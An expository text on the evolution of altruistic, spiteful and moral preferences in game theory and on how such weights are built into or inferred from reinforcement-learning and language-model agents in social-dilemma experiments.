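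### Weights that spread by their results

Among unrelated players, r is 0 and Hamilton's rule predicts selfishness. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari opened another route in 1992 with a method that Alger and Weibull (2018) survey in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. It has two steps:

1. Players have weights, and each pair plays the equilibrium that follows from their two weights.
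2. The material payoffs from that equilibrium determine which weights become more common.

A weight is stable if, in a population where everyone has it, rare newcomers with any other weight earn less than the residents. In a large population where people meet at random, newcomers almost always meet residents, so their success depends on how much they earn against residents.

In the harvesting game with two users, a fisher with weight a facing a neighbour with weight b earns

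(1 − a)(1 − ab)/(4 − (1 + a)(1 + b))².

The table gives this payoff for four kinds of newcomer.

| Newcomer's weight | Against a selfish fisher | Against a fisher with weight −1/3 | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.122 |
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| −1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

Spiteful newcomers to a selfish population earn more than the residents, so spite spreads. Once everyone has a weight of −1/3, no other weight does better against them. The two fishers then take three quarters of the resource and earn 0.094 each, compared with two thirds and 0.111 in the selfish population. Altruists would earn 0.122 among themselves, but while they are rare they almost never meet each other.

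The weight −1/3 comes from the neighbour's reaction. A neighbour with weight b cuts their catch by (1 + b)/2 for every extra unit the first fisher takes, which makes the first fisher's own fish more valuable. A fisher who foresaw this would take more than a selfish one. When the two catches are equal, a fisher with weight a = −(1 + b)/2 takes exactly as much as one with this foresight. The only weight that is the best answer to itself therefore solves a = −(1 + a)/2, which gives −1/3.

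### When effort encourages effort

Suppose instead that two partners choose efforts x and y, and the first earns x(1 − x) + kxy. With k = −1 this is the harvesting game. If k is positive, each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people hunt a large animal together. By the same reasoning about reactions, the stable weight is

α = k/(2 − k).

For k = 1/2, the stable weight is 1/3. Two partners with this weight each earn 0.469, compared with 0.444 for two selfish partners and 0.5 at the optimum, so in this case everyone gains as altruism spreads. The first altruist can succeed among selfish players. A selfish partner who sees the altruist working harder also works harder, and the altruist earns 0.446 instead of 0.444. The selfish partner earns even more, 0.465, but almost all other selfish players meet each other and earn 0.444.

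Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found the altruistic half of this pattern in 1998. They considered only weights from 0 to 1, so selfishness looked stable whenever k was negative. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out that spite does better there. Alger and Weibull later extended the pattern to a much wider class of games, showing that visible altruism can survive where one player's effort encourages the other's, and visible spite where one player's effort discourages the other's. They conjecture, so far without data, that people who lived by hunting big game may have evolved more altruism than people who gathered scarce roots and berries, since every berry one gatherer finds leaves fewer for the next.

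Firms can exploit the same reaction on purpose. Two firms that compete by choosing output are playing the harvesting game. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that each owner does best to reward the manager partly for sales, which makes the manager produce more and the rival produce less. When both owners do this, each firm earns 0.08 in the units of the table, less than each of two fishers with a weight of −1/3. How much both players lose depends on which dispositions are available.

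Evolution does not always settle on a single weight. In one version of the hawk–dove game, a hawk gets 4 and a dove gets 0 when they meet, two doves get 2 each, and two hawks lose 1 each. Anyone with a weight below −1/5 plays hawk against everybody, and a selfish player who recognises such a player plays dove. Suppose the population can contain only selfish players, players who always play hawk, and players who always play dove. A mixture of ten hawks to every three selfish players is then stable, because both types earn 2/13, or about 0.15. In a population of only selfish players, everyone would earn about 0.67.

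### Weights that others can't see

Spite benefits the fisher only because the neighbour sees it and takes less. If weights are hidden, a newcomer's neighbour in a selfish population expects another selfish fisher and takes 1/3. A newcomer with a weight of −1/3 then takes 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 a selfish fisher would earn in the same position. In a population where everyone has a weight of −1/3, a selfish newcomer earns 0.098 against the residents' 0.094. Hidden spite therefore can't spread among selfish fishers or last in a population that already has it.

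Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that stable play must be an equilibrium for selfish players when preferences are hidden and players meet at random in a very large population. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 for large enough finite populations.

Evolution can favour people who reject unfair offers if the population is small, because they cannot meet themselves and so have their own offers rejected less often than others do. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed this with an ultimatum game. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose two people divide 2 units, the proposer can offer an even split or keep 1.9, and everyone plays each role once. One person in the population rejects unfair offers, and nobody can tell who it is. All proposers still make the unfair offer, since it will probably be accepted. The rejecter gets nothing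 as a responder but always gets 1.9 as a proposer. In a population of ten, each of the others meets the rejecter one time in nine and averages a total of 1.79 from the two roles. This is less than the rejecter gets, so the disposition to reject spreads. In a population of 100, the others average 1.98, which is more than the rejecter gets, so the disposition disappears.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that when players know each other's preferences, selfishness is unstable in almost all two-player games, whatever other disposition is available. They also studied players who see each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. In the harvesting game, the stable weight is about −0.21 if weights are visible in half of the meetings, compared with 0 if they are always hidden and −1/3 if they are always visible.

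Visibility can also favour cooperation, if players can treat their own kind differently. In a population of defectors, newcomers can defect against residents at no loss and gain by cooperating with each other. For that reason, Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are visible, only outcomes that maximise the payoff of two players who act alike can be stable. The spiteful fishers' equilibrium does not meet this condition. Newcomers who took 3/8 of the resource against residents and 1/4 against each other would earn 0.094 against residents and 0.125 against each other. The spiteful weight of −1/3 is stable only against players who give everybody the same weight.

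According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), efficiency still plays a role when preferences are harder to observe, as long as there is any chance of observing them. When that chance is close to zero, however, a definite choice can be stable only if it is an equilibrium in material payoffs.

Players can also gain by faking a visible weight. A selfish fisher who merely looked spiteful would make the neighbour back off and could still choose the most profitable catch. Some economists reply that anger and blushing are hard to fake. In the model of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the abilities to read and deceive others evolve together with preferences, and in general only efficient outcomes are stable.

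Players may also choose their partners instead of meeting them at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish types then do well only in games where selfish players have an efficient equilibrium, which rules out the prisoners' dilemma. Types who always aim for the efficient outcome can also do poorly if some efficient outcome gives the partners unequal payoffs.

### Hidden preferences among people who are alike

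Random meeting is a strong assumption. People deal more with relatives, neighbours and those who share their upbringing, so people with the same rare disposition meet each other more often than they would by chance. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a carrier of a very rare disposition has a partner who also carries it. It is 0 for random meetings and 1/2 for full siblings who each inherit the disposition from one parent or the other.

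Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences survive if nobody can see anyone else's. They allowed almost any preferences, not only weights on others' payoffs. The ones that survive belong to a player who maximises

(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other does) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same).

The weight κ is the player's degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is selfish. One with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. The stable degree of morality is equal to σ, for the following reasons:

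1. Rare newcomers who choose x among residents who choose y meet each other with probability σ. Their average payoff is (1 − σ) × (payoff of x against y) + σ × (payoff of x against x).
2. Residents with κ = σ maximise exactly this expression.
3. The residents' own choice is therefore already the most profitable one for any newcomer, and newcomers who choose differently earn less.

The expression in the first step is Grafen's formula for contests between relatives, with σ in place of r. Both parts of what moral players maximise are their own payoff, so they aren't trying to benefit anyone else.

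In the harvesting game, the moral player's best choice satisfies (1 − κ)(1 − 2x − y) + κ(1 − 4x) = 0. If both players choose the same amount, each takes

x = 1/(3 + κ).

Two altruists each take 1/(3 + α), so an observer could not tell a morality of 1/2 from an altruism of 1/2. Two brothers with κ = 1/2 each take 2/7 and earn 0.122. Carriers of a rare gene for selfishness would take 0.343 but average only 0.118, because half of their brothers would carry the gene and overfish too.

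Brothers who can see each other's weights do worse, because kinship favours altruism but the neighbour's tendency to back off favours spite. Under Alger and Weibull's condition for visible weights, the stable weight in the harvesting game with σ = 1/2 is exactly 0, so the brothers act selfishly and earn 0.111.

In another of their models, adult siblings produce food under uncertainty and can share it afterwards. Less altruism evolves in harsher environments, even though sharing is most valuable there. Siblings in these environments work hard, so a slightly less altruistic one can count on help when their own harvest fails, which makes altruists easier to exploit.

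### Morality and altruism in coordination games

The two motives lead to different behaviour when the choice is all-or-nothing. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) shows this with a coordination game. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ.

If both players are choosing B, an altruist who switches alone leaves both with 0, so even a full altruist stays with B. A moral player values staying at 1 and switching at 2κ, because they give weight κ to the payoff of 2 they would get if the other player switched too. Switching is as good as staying when κ is 1/2 and better when κ is higher. The same calculation applies to a rare gene for choosing A, whose carriers earn 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise.

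In the prisoners' dilemma, the payoffs determine whether altruism or morality can sustain cooperation at a lower weight. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two players need a morality of 1/2 or an altruism of 2/3. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, they need a morality of 1/3 or an altruism of only 1/4. A moral player considers what defection would be worth if both defected, rather than the partner's loss, so the moral threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

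A lone moral player can do harm. When A pays 2 and B pays 1 for each other person who makes the same choice, someone who switches to A while everyone else chooses B earns nothing and lowers everyone else's payoff by 1. Several moral players can start a cascade, though. A selfish person switches to A once a third of the others have, and someone with κ = 1/4 switches once 22% have. Someone with κ above 1/2 switches even if nobody else has. If more than a third of a large group have κ above 1/2, everybody ends up choosing A, including the selfish.

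Researchers still disagree about how general the moral result is. *Homo Moralis* assumes that the moral type has only one best reply to its own equilibrium choice. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem as published in 2013 and a way to repair the theorem. It also shows that if players can randomise in equilibrium, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. For example, Grafen's formula and a weight of 1/4 on the sibling's payoff both imply that the half-siblings in the prisoners' dilemma cooperate 10% of the time.

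## Weights in artificial agents

Selection and imitation can change the weights in a population over many generations, but an engineer can write a weight directly into a program, as a maker of self-driving cars might. Researchers can then study what behaviour the weight leads to. They also do the reverse, watching how a program plays and calculating the weight that would explain its choices. This inferred weight may not correspond to any concern for others in the program.

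### Mixing rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn it more reward, a number that the designer attaches to events such as collecting an apple. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn in the same environment. Researchers give them weights as follows:

1. At each step, every agent observes its surroundings and acts.
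2. The environment pays each agent its own reward, which is its material payoff.
3. A line of code replaces this reward with a mixture, such as the agent's own reward plus α times the sum of the others'.
4. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise the total of its mixed rewards over time.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer used such a mixture in stag hunts, another name for assurance games, and proved that it makes learners more likely to settle at the good equilibrium. The reason is the same as in the herders' assurance game, where even slight altruists needed less confidence that their neighbour would keep a small herd before doing so themselves.

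In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion instead. Kevin McKee and colleagues followed in 2020 with the angle from social psychology. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write their formula as

own reward − w × |target angle − current angle|.

The tangent of an agent's current angle is the others' average recent reward divided by its own. An agent with a target of 45° loses reward whenever its recent reward is above or below the others' average. Two agents who earn 1 each and two who earn 100 each are all at 45°, so the angle gives an agent no reason to raise everyone's rewards in equal proportion. A weight of 1 on the others' rewards does give it a reason, although psychologists also describe that weight as 45°.

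### The weight that a game over time requires

Most experiments use two small video games. In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. Neither game has a single move called "cooperate", so the thresholds for one-shot games don't apply directly.

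Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) extended Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level to such games for two players in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*. They look for critical states, which are moments from which cooperating or defecting for the rest of the game has the payoffs of a social dilemma. T, R, P and S are then a player's expected total payoffs from that moment on. Each critical state has its own selfishness level, and the level of the whole game is the highest of these. For example, if one critical state requires a weight of 2/3 and all the others require only 1/11, the whole game requires 2/3.

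The formula for each state, (T − R)/(2R − T), is correct only if S is 0, because the general denominator is 2R − T − S. Leaving out S would give the herders a threshold of 1/10 instead of 1/11.

The critical states of Clean Up and Commons Harvest are too complicated to list, so Roesch and colleagues set the weight by hand. Adding 100 times welfare to each agent's reward, which corresponds to α = 0.99, clearly raised the total in both games. The experiment shows that almost fully altruistic agents do better than selfish ones, but not how little altruism would have been enough.

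Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried to measure that minimum. Their agents sign a contract to exchange rewards. Each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so that

α = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

Two fishers who swap half their earnings act like full altruists. The swap needs no outside budget, unlike a scheme that pays them bonuses.

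The self-interest level is the largest share of their payoffs that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. This is stricter than the selfishness level, which requires only that cooperation be an equilibrium. In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, the players therefore need to meet the higher threshold of 2/3 instead of 1/4, and can keep at most 60% of their payoffs.

When n people contribute to a common pot with multiplier m, the largest share of their own rewards they can keep while still having an incentive to contribute is m/n. With a multiplier of 1.6, each person can keep 40% in a group of four but only 1.6% in a group of a hundred. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) likewise concludes that some dilemmas with many participants require them to share almost everything. Between these two groups, the weight each person must place on another's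 payoff, relative to their own, rises only from 0.5 to 0.62. People in the larger group must give away more mainly because there are more people to share with.

For the video games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training:

1. One selfish agent learns the game alone, and the researchers add others one at a time.
2. The full group starts to exchange rewards. The researchers raise the weight in stages from 0.05 to 1, with 9,000 games of further training at each stage.
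3. They repeat the whole process five times and compare the group's total reward at each weight.
4. The answer is the smallest weight whose total is not statistically worse than the best.

The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish habits, so they have to abandon a bad outcome as well as keep to a good one. In Commons Harvest, two to four selfish agents managed the apples well in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. The table shows totals for one of the seven-player games.

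| Share of own reward kept | Weight α | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.2 | 208 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 295 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 540 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 510 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 524 |

The total nearly doubles between weights of 0.33 and 0.4 and then levels off, roughly as it would if there were a threshold. The true threshold may be a little lower, because agents at each stage have also practised for longer than those at the stage before.

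### Efficient teams with one rich member

Full altruists care about the total payoff and not about who gets it, which can lead to unequal outcomes among learning agents. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up in which the cleaning tool fails half the time. When both agents received the average of their rewards, which is equivalent to a weight of 1, in all ten runs one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate the apples. These pairs earned a total of 0.18 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs.

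Wei and colleagues then let the weight fall as the other agent gets richer, using the type of curve that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students' choices. With the best settings, an agent valued the other's reward 2.3 times as much as its own when their rewards were equal, and the weight fell to 1 only when the agent had about a third as much as the other. Pairs with these settings earned 0.31 per step, and both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs.

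Xu and colleagues put the weight on the logarithm of each agent's long-run total. Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying the totals, so outcomes of 25 each (a product of 625) beat outcomes of 55 and 10 (a product of 550), although the second pair has 30% more in total. In the prisoners' dilemma with T = 7, R = 3 and S = 1, mutual cooperation needs a weight of 2 and isn't even the optimum. With logarithms, it is the best outcome, and the threshold is

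(log T − log R)/(log R − log S) = 0.77.

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the herders' loss of 1 means a constant would first have to be added to all their payoffs. The threshold depends on that constant, and is 0.03 if 2 is added and 0.06 if 12 is added. The ordinary threshold is 1/11 in both cases.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on seven agents in Clean Up, all with a weight of 1. Agents that maximised the plain sum collected about 40 apples per game. Only two learned to harvest, so the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was near 0.8. Agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120, in nearly equal shares.

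The plain sum doesn't explain all of this gap. When every weight is 1, every optimum is an equilibrium, so the agents could have collected far more and would have had no reason to stop, but they failed to learn how. An agent whose reward comes mostly from what six others do can hardly tell which of its own actions helped. Xu and colleagues accept that newer learning methods might do better with the plain sum. Among their own agents, which used logarithms, those with a weight of 0.7 collected the most apples in the main series of runs and those with a weight of 1 the fewest.

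### Agents that differ, and agents that can't see each other's rewards

Aversion to inequality can backfire when agents are unequal from the start. Demir and colleagues put ten agents in Commons Harvest, where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. In this version, agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. Under inequality aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. Under the angle formula, the low earners fired at the high earners, since this narrowed the gap.

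The remedy is to compare each agent's payoff with the range of payoffs that agent could get. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three, so a raw comparison makes the betrayer look worse off. If each prisoner's outcomes are rescaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, the betrayer scores 1 and the partner 0. With this correction, both kinds of agent in Commons Harvest harvested more sustainably, and the low earners no longer singled out the high earners.

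A fixed weight also causes problems when agents are unequal. In another of their games, two agents collect coins of two colours, and taking the other's coin earns 1 but makes the other lose 2. Going by these immediate payoffs, an agent with a weight above 1/2 leaves the other's coin alone. When one agent earns 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, with the penalties scaled to match, this threshold falls to 1/6 for the low earner and rises to 3/2 for the high earner. Demir and colleagues therefore allow each agent its own weight.

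These methods usually assume that agents can read each other's rewards, which competing carmakers, for example, would have no reason to reveal. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward and then applies the same predictor to what it sees others do, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place.

One test used the game Escape Room. With five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best total is therefore 17. A lone puller achieves nothing, so nobody pulling is an equilibrium at any weight. Selfish learners never left this equilibrium, but altruistic learners reached 17 whether they saw the others' rewards or only guessed them.

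In Clean Up with five agents, altruists that saw the real rewards harvested the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that guessed the rewards harvested about 12% less, and each did roughly a fifth of the eating and a fifth of the cleaning. Guessing worked less well in Commons Harvest. Agents that guessed collected twice as much in total as selfish agents, and agents that saw the real rewards collected even more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

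Agents' guesses about each other's rewards are wrong if they value things differently. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the others still assumed they valued it at 1. The group nevertheless divided its rewards more evenly than agents who saw the true values, and earned a similar total.

### Fitting a weight to language models

Researchers can't look up how much weight a language model puts on other players' payoffs, so Yao and colleagues tried to infer it from the model's play. They ran each Google Gemini Pro agent in a separate session so that no agent could read another's reasoning. The agents played the Kelly mechanism, where users bid for shares of a resource, and a Cournot game between firms.

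Their behaviour depended heavily on the instructions:

- Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round gave their best replies and settled at the selfish equilibrium.
- Agents told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their choices slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves.
- Agents who didn't know how many rounds there were switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.
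- Agents told how to collaborate over ten rounds did so.

The collaborative instructions explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and the costs would fall. They also advised bidding well below the equilibrium as a signal, matching low bids, and punishing high ones.

With a resource worth 2, selfish users bid 0.5 each and earn 0.5 each after paying. In one run, Agent 1 cut its bid to 0.1 and Agent 2 cut its bid to 0.2. Agent 1 then earned 0.57 but kept its bid, reasoning that both would earn 0.90 if Agent 2 matched it. Agent 2 was earning 1.13, so matching would have reduced its earnings in the short run. Over repeated runs, bids still fell towards the best outcome for the two users, which left less for whoever collects the bids.

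To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues fitted the payoff

π_i + α × (the others' estimated payoffs) − (γ/2) × (the sum of squared gaps between i's action and the others').

The parameter γ measures a dislike of unequal actions. Agents didn't know each other's payoffs and assumed that the others were like themselves, much as the agents of Mohamed and colleagues did.

The Cournot game was the harvesting game on a larger scale. A firm that produces x_i earns x_i(15 − X), where X is total output. Two selfish firms produce 5 each and earn 25, while two that maximise their joint profit produce 3.75 each and earn 28.1. If γ is 0, an agent that produces x_i against x_j must have a weight of

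α = (15 − 2x_i − x_j)/x_j.

The table gives one agent's values. The first five rows come from the opening of a game, and the last two from the end of one.

| Round | Agent's output | Other's output, as used in the fit | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 (last) | 5.25 | 4.5 | 0 |

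Yao and colleagues interpret the rising weight as growing trust. They summarise how it changes with a rule that multiplies three factors. The first is 1 if agents can see each other's actions and close to 0 if they see only the total. The second is the fraction of rounds remaining, and the third shrinks quickly when the other agent produces more than the cooperative amount. The penalty γ rises when the other agent overproduces and falls when that agent cuts back. It drops to 0 in the last round, or when matching the other's output would cost too much.

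The evidence for the first factor comes from larger groups, where agents that saw everyone's output cooperated. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its own profit. Cooperation also broke down when one firm's product was worth much more than the other's, and both firms abruptly went back to selfish best replies.

### Strategy or preference?

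The fitted weight is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the agent cares. In rounds 3 to 5 the agent produced 3.75 every time, yet its fitted weight doubled from 0.5 to 1 because the other agent's output had changed. The rule for the weight also doesn't match the fitted values well. In a ten-round game it allows a weight of at most 0.6 in round 5, when the fitted weight was 1.

Fitting two parameters to a single choice adds to the problem. In one test, the researchers forced the other firm's output up to 5.625, and the agent produced 5. They inferred that α had dropped to 0 and γ had risen to 1. A slightly spiteful agent with α = −1/9 and γ = 0 would have made the same choice, and so would a full altruist with γ = 10. A selfish player might also return to 5 after a betrayal, since that is the output in the selfish equilibrium. When the researchers then cut the other firm's output to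 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues report this as α = 1 and γ = 0, but by their own equation α would have to be 2.

A selfish player can also have reason to hold back in a repeated game. Patient selfish fishers may each take only a quarter of the resource because they fear a return to overfishing, and the firms here are playing the same game. If the players know which round is last, the threat should strictly fail in that round and therefore in every earlier one, but a selfish player may still cooperate for a while if it thinks the other will cooperate in return. The instructions told each agent to cooperate on that condition.

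The last round best separates the two explanations because nothing an agent does there can affect later play. An agent that valued the other's profit as much as its own would still have held back. This agent chose its selfish best reply, and its fitted weight fell to 0. A cleaner test would have the agents play once, without advice in the prompt, or divide tokens as Andreoni and Miller's students did. Yao and colleagues say that their results depend on the prompt and the model.

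### Larger groups of language models

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) let 225 language-model agents choose among nine city blocks with room for 50 people each. Residents are happiest in a half-full block, and they prefer a slightly too full block to a slightly too empty one. The best arrangement puts 25 people in each block, but selfish residents of emptier blocks move to crowded ones.

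Someone who leaves a block of 20 people for one of 29 raises their own satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers everyone else's by 1.34 in total, so a weight of only 0.075 on others' satisfaction is enough to make them stay. Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B mostly favoured their own satisfaction, though they became more altruistic when the agents could post on a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models favoured the group even when this lowered their own satisfaction. The prompt asked all the models to consider both their own satisfaction and the group's, so the comparison shows how each one balances two stated goals. They may behave differently without that instruction.

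In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the instructions, asking three models for either "collective" strategies (also worded as "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial") or "selfish" ones (also worded with synonyms). Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, which could play in groups of up to 256. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible course of play by three opponents in a seven-round game.

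| Model | Public good: collective | Public good: selfish | Shared resource: collective | Shared resource: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 67% | 15% |

The same word therefore leads different models to behave quite differently. In the public-good game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players. An agent with a fixed weight would either always contribute or never contribute, but most collective strategies contribute only under certain conditions. Claude's and GPT's strategies were closest to contributing if at least one of the three opponents had done so in the previous round, while Gemini's were closest to contributing only if all three had.

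Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude and tended to copy others who earned more. In groups of four, 40% of users in the public-good game ended up with a collective attitude, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. The shared-resource game showed the same pattern, with welfare falling from 91% to 15%.

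The weight needed to contribute to the public good rises only from 1/3 in a group of four to 0.49 in a group of 64, which hardly explains this collapse. But users copied whatever earned more, and a contributor's net loss per unit almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. Small groups also give cooperation a better chance, because some happen to contain only collective agents, who then earn more than members of other groups.
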